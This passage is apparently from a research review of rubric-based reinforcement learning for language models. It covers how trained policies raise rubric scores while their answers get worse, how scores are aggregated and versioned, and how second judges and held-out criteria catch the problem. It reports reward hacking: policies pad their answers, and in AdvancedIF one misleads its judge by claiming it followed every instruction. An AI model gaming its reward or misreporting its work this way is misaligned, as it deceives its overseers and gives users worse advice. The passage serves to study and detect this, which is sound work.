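A test for gaps in the rubric used the three panel models to compare answers from the untrained policy with answers from the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but chose the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged without it. The same models made both judgments, so a weak judge cannot explain the reversal.

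The models also rated individual qualities from 1 to 7, without seeing the rubric:

| Quality | Medical prompts, before training | After | HealthBench, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
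| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what the rubrics leave out. About nine tenths of the rubric weight rewards an answer for including something, and the policy learned to include more. After training, it met 42.5% of these criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, with the largest rise for safety disclaimers. Compliance with criteria about errors and things to avoid fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. As the policy met more of the criteria that reward inclusion, its answers contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. These are correlations, and the team does not claim to have shown the cause.

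The comparison without the rubric has its own standards, however. The models must assess conciseness and relevance separately, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. These requirements are reasonable for medical advice, but they favour the untrained policy's shorter answers. The study did not measure which answers people preferred. The much smaller decline on HealthBench also suggests that the damage depends on the prompts.

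The published pass rates show that no set of weights most people would defend would have revealed the problem. Without the 1.1% of weight that the team could not classify, the score rises from 29.7 to 43.1, a gain of 13.4 points. If criteria about what to include and what to avoid each had half the weight, the score would rise from 39.6 to 46.1, a gain of 6.5 points. Anyone who compared the old score under the old weights with the new score under the new weights would report a gain of 16.4 points. For the gain to disappear, criteria about errors and things to avoid would need 88% of the weight.

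### Missing criteria or additive aggregation?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same kind of reversal but attributes it to additive aggregation. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If missing criteria are the whole cause, adding them should repair a weighted sum, and regrouping the existing criteria should not help. Regrouping should be enough if additive aggregation is the whole cause.

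Neither prediction holds completely. In the ablations described earlier, regrouping the old criteria recovered part of the lost appropriateness, and so did adding a criterion about scope and fit to the person. ProRubric's lead over the weighted sum shrank only from 10.8 points to 8.9 when both included the added criterion, so the two effects are largely separate. Even the best combination, the added criterion with implicit aggregation, scored 44.1, 10 points below the untrained model.

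It is also unclear what the added criterion corrected. The training judge marked it as unmet in 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. This rose to 81.7% when the team inserted extra rubric terms into the answers, but only to 57.1% when it deleted the key sentence from them. The criterion therefore mostly discouraged padding and did little to discourage omitting the most important advice.

Changing how scores are combined can also effectively add criteria, because a judge that gives one overall rating may penalise padding even if the rubric never mentions it. A cleaner test would collect a separate verdict on each criterion and combine them with a program, so that nothing outside the rubric could affect the reward. Lv and colleagues' hard gates worked this way, but their benchmarks did not measure appropriateness.

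Better criteria can also help without replacing the weighted sum. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept equal weights and changed only the criteria. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A separate judge confirms the fault, and another model revises the rubric until that answer loses credit. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly and 74.0% for the strongest competing method. When used for training, they gave the best result in 13 of 15 settings. These results support filling gaps in rubrics, but they do not show how much such repairs would prevent models from falling below their untrained performance.

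*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) gives an example of a gap found without a training run. It tests generated rubrics on questions that the available evidence cannot settle. In one case, an answer that gave a false, definite probability scored 64 points higher than an honest answer.

Removing compensation between criteria does not prevent exploitation either. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded an answer only if it met every criterion. In early runs, the policy still misled the judge by writing that it had followed all the instructions. The team added two criteria to detect such tricks and reported that this solved the problem.

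An experiment could separate the two explanations by training four policies from the same starting point, one for each combination of rubric (original or more complete) and scoring method (a sum or a program that combines separate verdicts). People who had not seen the test criteria would write the missing ones, and each would get an ordinary weight. Other people would then compare the trained policies' answers with the untrained model's. If the more complete rubric restored quality under the sum, missing criteria would be the better explanation. If only combining the verdicts with a program restored it, the better explanation would be that the scores were added. Until someone runs this test, a developer should check for both problems.

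### Separate weights and numbered versions

A developer who wants to change the training weights should keep a separate, fixed set of evaluation weights, as Tyagi and colleagues did for POW3R. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, which amounts to setting their weights to zero, but always evaluates with the full rubric, so scores from different steps remain comparable. Fixed evaluation weights prevent weight changes from affecting the scores, but they cannot reveal a criterion that has lost its meaning, a biased judge or a fault that the rubric omits.

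The evaluation rubric also needs a version number, and the record for each version should include everything that can change a score: the criteria, the weights, the aggregation rule, the treatment of criteria that do not apply, the test prompts, and the judge with its exact instructions. RULERS locks the criteria for a similar reason. Mahmoud and colleagues' results show why the record should include the aggregation rule. On HealthBench, their untrained model scores 0.212 if penalties count only in the numerator and 0.474 if the verdicts on negative criteria are flipped. After training, the scores are 0.308 and 0.539, so the same answers show a relative improvement of 45% under the first rule and 14% under the second.

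Flipping the verdicts can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose one prompt has 10 positive points and no penalties, and another has 10 positive points and 30 penalty points. Flipping leaves the models' score difference on the first prompt unchanged and divides the difference on the second by four. A model that trails by 0.1 on the first prompt and leads by 0.2 on the second is ahead by 0.05 on average under the original rule, but behind by 0.025 after flipping.

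Version numbers show when two scores used different rules, but not when a provider changes a judge without announcing it or renaming the judge. To check for this, the developer can periodically have the judge regrade a fixed set of old answers and look for changed verdicts.

### Rescoring and pass rates

Whenever the evaluation weights change, the developer should rescore the old answers and publish both results. If only the weights changed, the developer can recompute the scores from the stored verdicts. If the judge or the wording of a criterion also changed, the stored answers have to be judged again. If the prompts changed, the old model has to answer the new ones, so the developer has to keep its checkpoint as well.

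Rescoring detects gains that come only from the weights. It does not make the comparison entirely fair, because the new policy may have trained on criteria that the old one never encountered. If version 2 of the fever rubric rewards naming the temperature that counts as a fever, a policy trained on version 2 will probably do better on that criterion. The difference in behaviour is real, but it is little evidence that the new policy is better at anything else.

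Pass rates for each criterion show losses that a total can hide. In the example at the start of the section, they would show that A fell from 40% to 30%. They also let readers apply their own weights. When rubrics differ between prompts, a developer can publish pass rates by category, though totals calculated from these rates are only approximate. Recalculating Mahmoud and colleagues' scores from their eight categories gives 29.4 before training and 43.0 after, close to the published 29.2 and 42.7.

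Readers can recalculate a veto or a grouped score from published verdicts for each answer, but not from pass rates alone. If criteria A and B each have a pass rate of 50%, the share of answers that meet both could be anything from 0% to 50%. Publishing pass rates or verdicts doesn't show whether the verdicts are right or whether a pass still indicates quality.

### Held-out criteria

Held-out criteria test whether training improved anything beyond what the reward measured. The physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* served this purpose and showed a loss that the coverage score did not reflect.

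Choosing the held-out criteria at random from the training rubric gives a weaker test. If B stays in the reward and D does not, training on B will probably also raise D's pass rate, because both concern the temperature. *Rubric Dropout* measured this kind of overlap after removing about half the criteria at random. A removed criterion's strongest correlation with any remaining one averaged 0.41, counting only criteria whose verdicts varied. Removing correlated criteria together in groups lowered the average to 0.07, but the groups were based on the verdicts themselves, so this result shows what is possible under ideal conditions.

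A developer should therefore hold out whole groups of related criteria, or ask people who did not write the training rubric to supply new ones. These criteria still cannot reveal a fault that nobody thought to describe. Comparing answers without the rubric, or reading a sample of them, can help find such faults. In *Rubric Dropout*, every answer from late in the science run with the full rubric reached the length limit, which anyone looking at the answers would notice.

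### A second judge

A second judge detects false credit from the first. *Rubric Dropout* gives a practical schedule for this check. Every 20 steps, the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a second judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) graded answers to prompts from outside the training data. Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token, so the team used it only for these checks. On medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, which alone would have led a developer to continue training, but Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

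The paper correctly argues that a fixed bias in the second judge cannot cause such a divergence, because it would shift the whole curve by the same amount. But a bias can also depend on the answers. If a judge deducts one point for every 1,000 characters and the answers grow from 3,000 to 11,000, its scores fall by eight points even if nothing else gets worse. The team acknowledges that the curves alone cannot exclude errors that change with the policy, so it also looked at which criteria the judges disagreed about.

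Two judges can share an error, especially if they come from the same model family, and agreement between them does not show that the rubric is complete. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give the training judge a known bias and observe how the policy exploits it. A developer could do the same on a small scale to test whether the second judge detects the exploitation.

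Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten answers per prompt, and calculate how probable the policy finds the same answers when it cannot see the rubric. For each prompt $x$ with rubric $C$, the measure is

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\bigr]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $y$ is a sampled answer and the log probabilities are averages per token. The value is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so it could tell a developer when to stop. But its target is an answer written to satisfy the rubric, so it cannot detect a gap in the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, it kept improving although the panel, without the rubric, rated the final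 answers worse.

### When evaluation results guide the next change

Each of these checks loses some independence when its results influence training. Suppose a developer sees a held-out criterion's pass rate fall, raises the weight of a related training criterion and trains again. After several rounds, the developer has selected weights that do well on the held-out criterion, even though it was never part of the reward. The second judge's scores also lose some independence if the developer uses them to choose which weights or checkpoint to keep.

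Chance alone can make such a selection look successful. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across repeated runs of the weighted sum. If a developer tried ten equally good sets of weights once each, the best run would score about 3.4 points above the average of the ten. On average, a new run with the winning weights would score no higher than new runs with the others.

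To limit this problem, a developer can divide the held-out criteria and test prompts into two sets, using the first to guide changes to the weights and saving the second for the final comparison. The developer should report how often they consulted each set and how many weightings they tried. Once results from the second set have influenced a new version, that set becomes part of the first, and the next version needs a new final set.

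Stating in advance what result would count as success also helps. The ProRubric team required its method to lead the weighted sum by at least 10 points with a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, and by at least 5 with a strong one. The leads were 11.1 and 4.3 points, and the paper reports that the second test failed. Without a preset threshold, the 4.3-point lead could easily have looked like a success.
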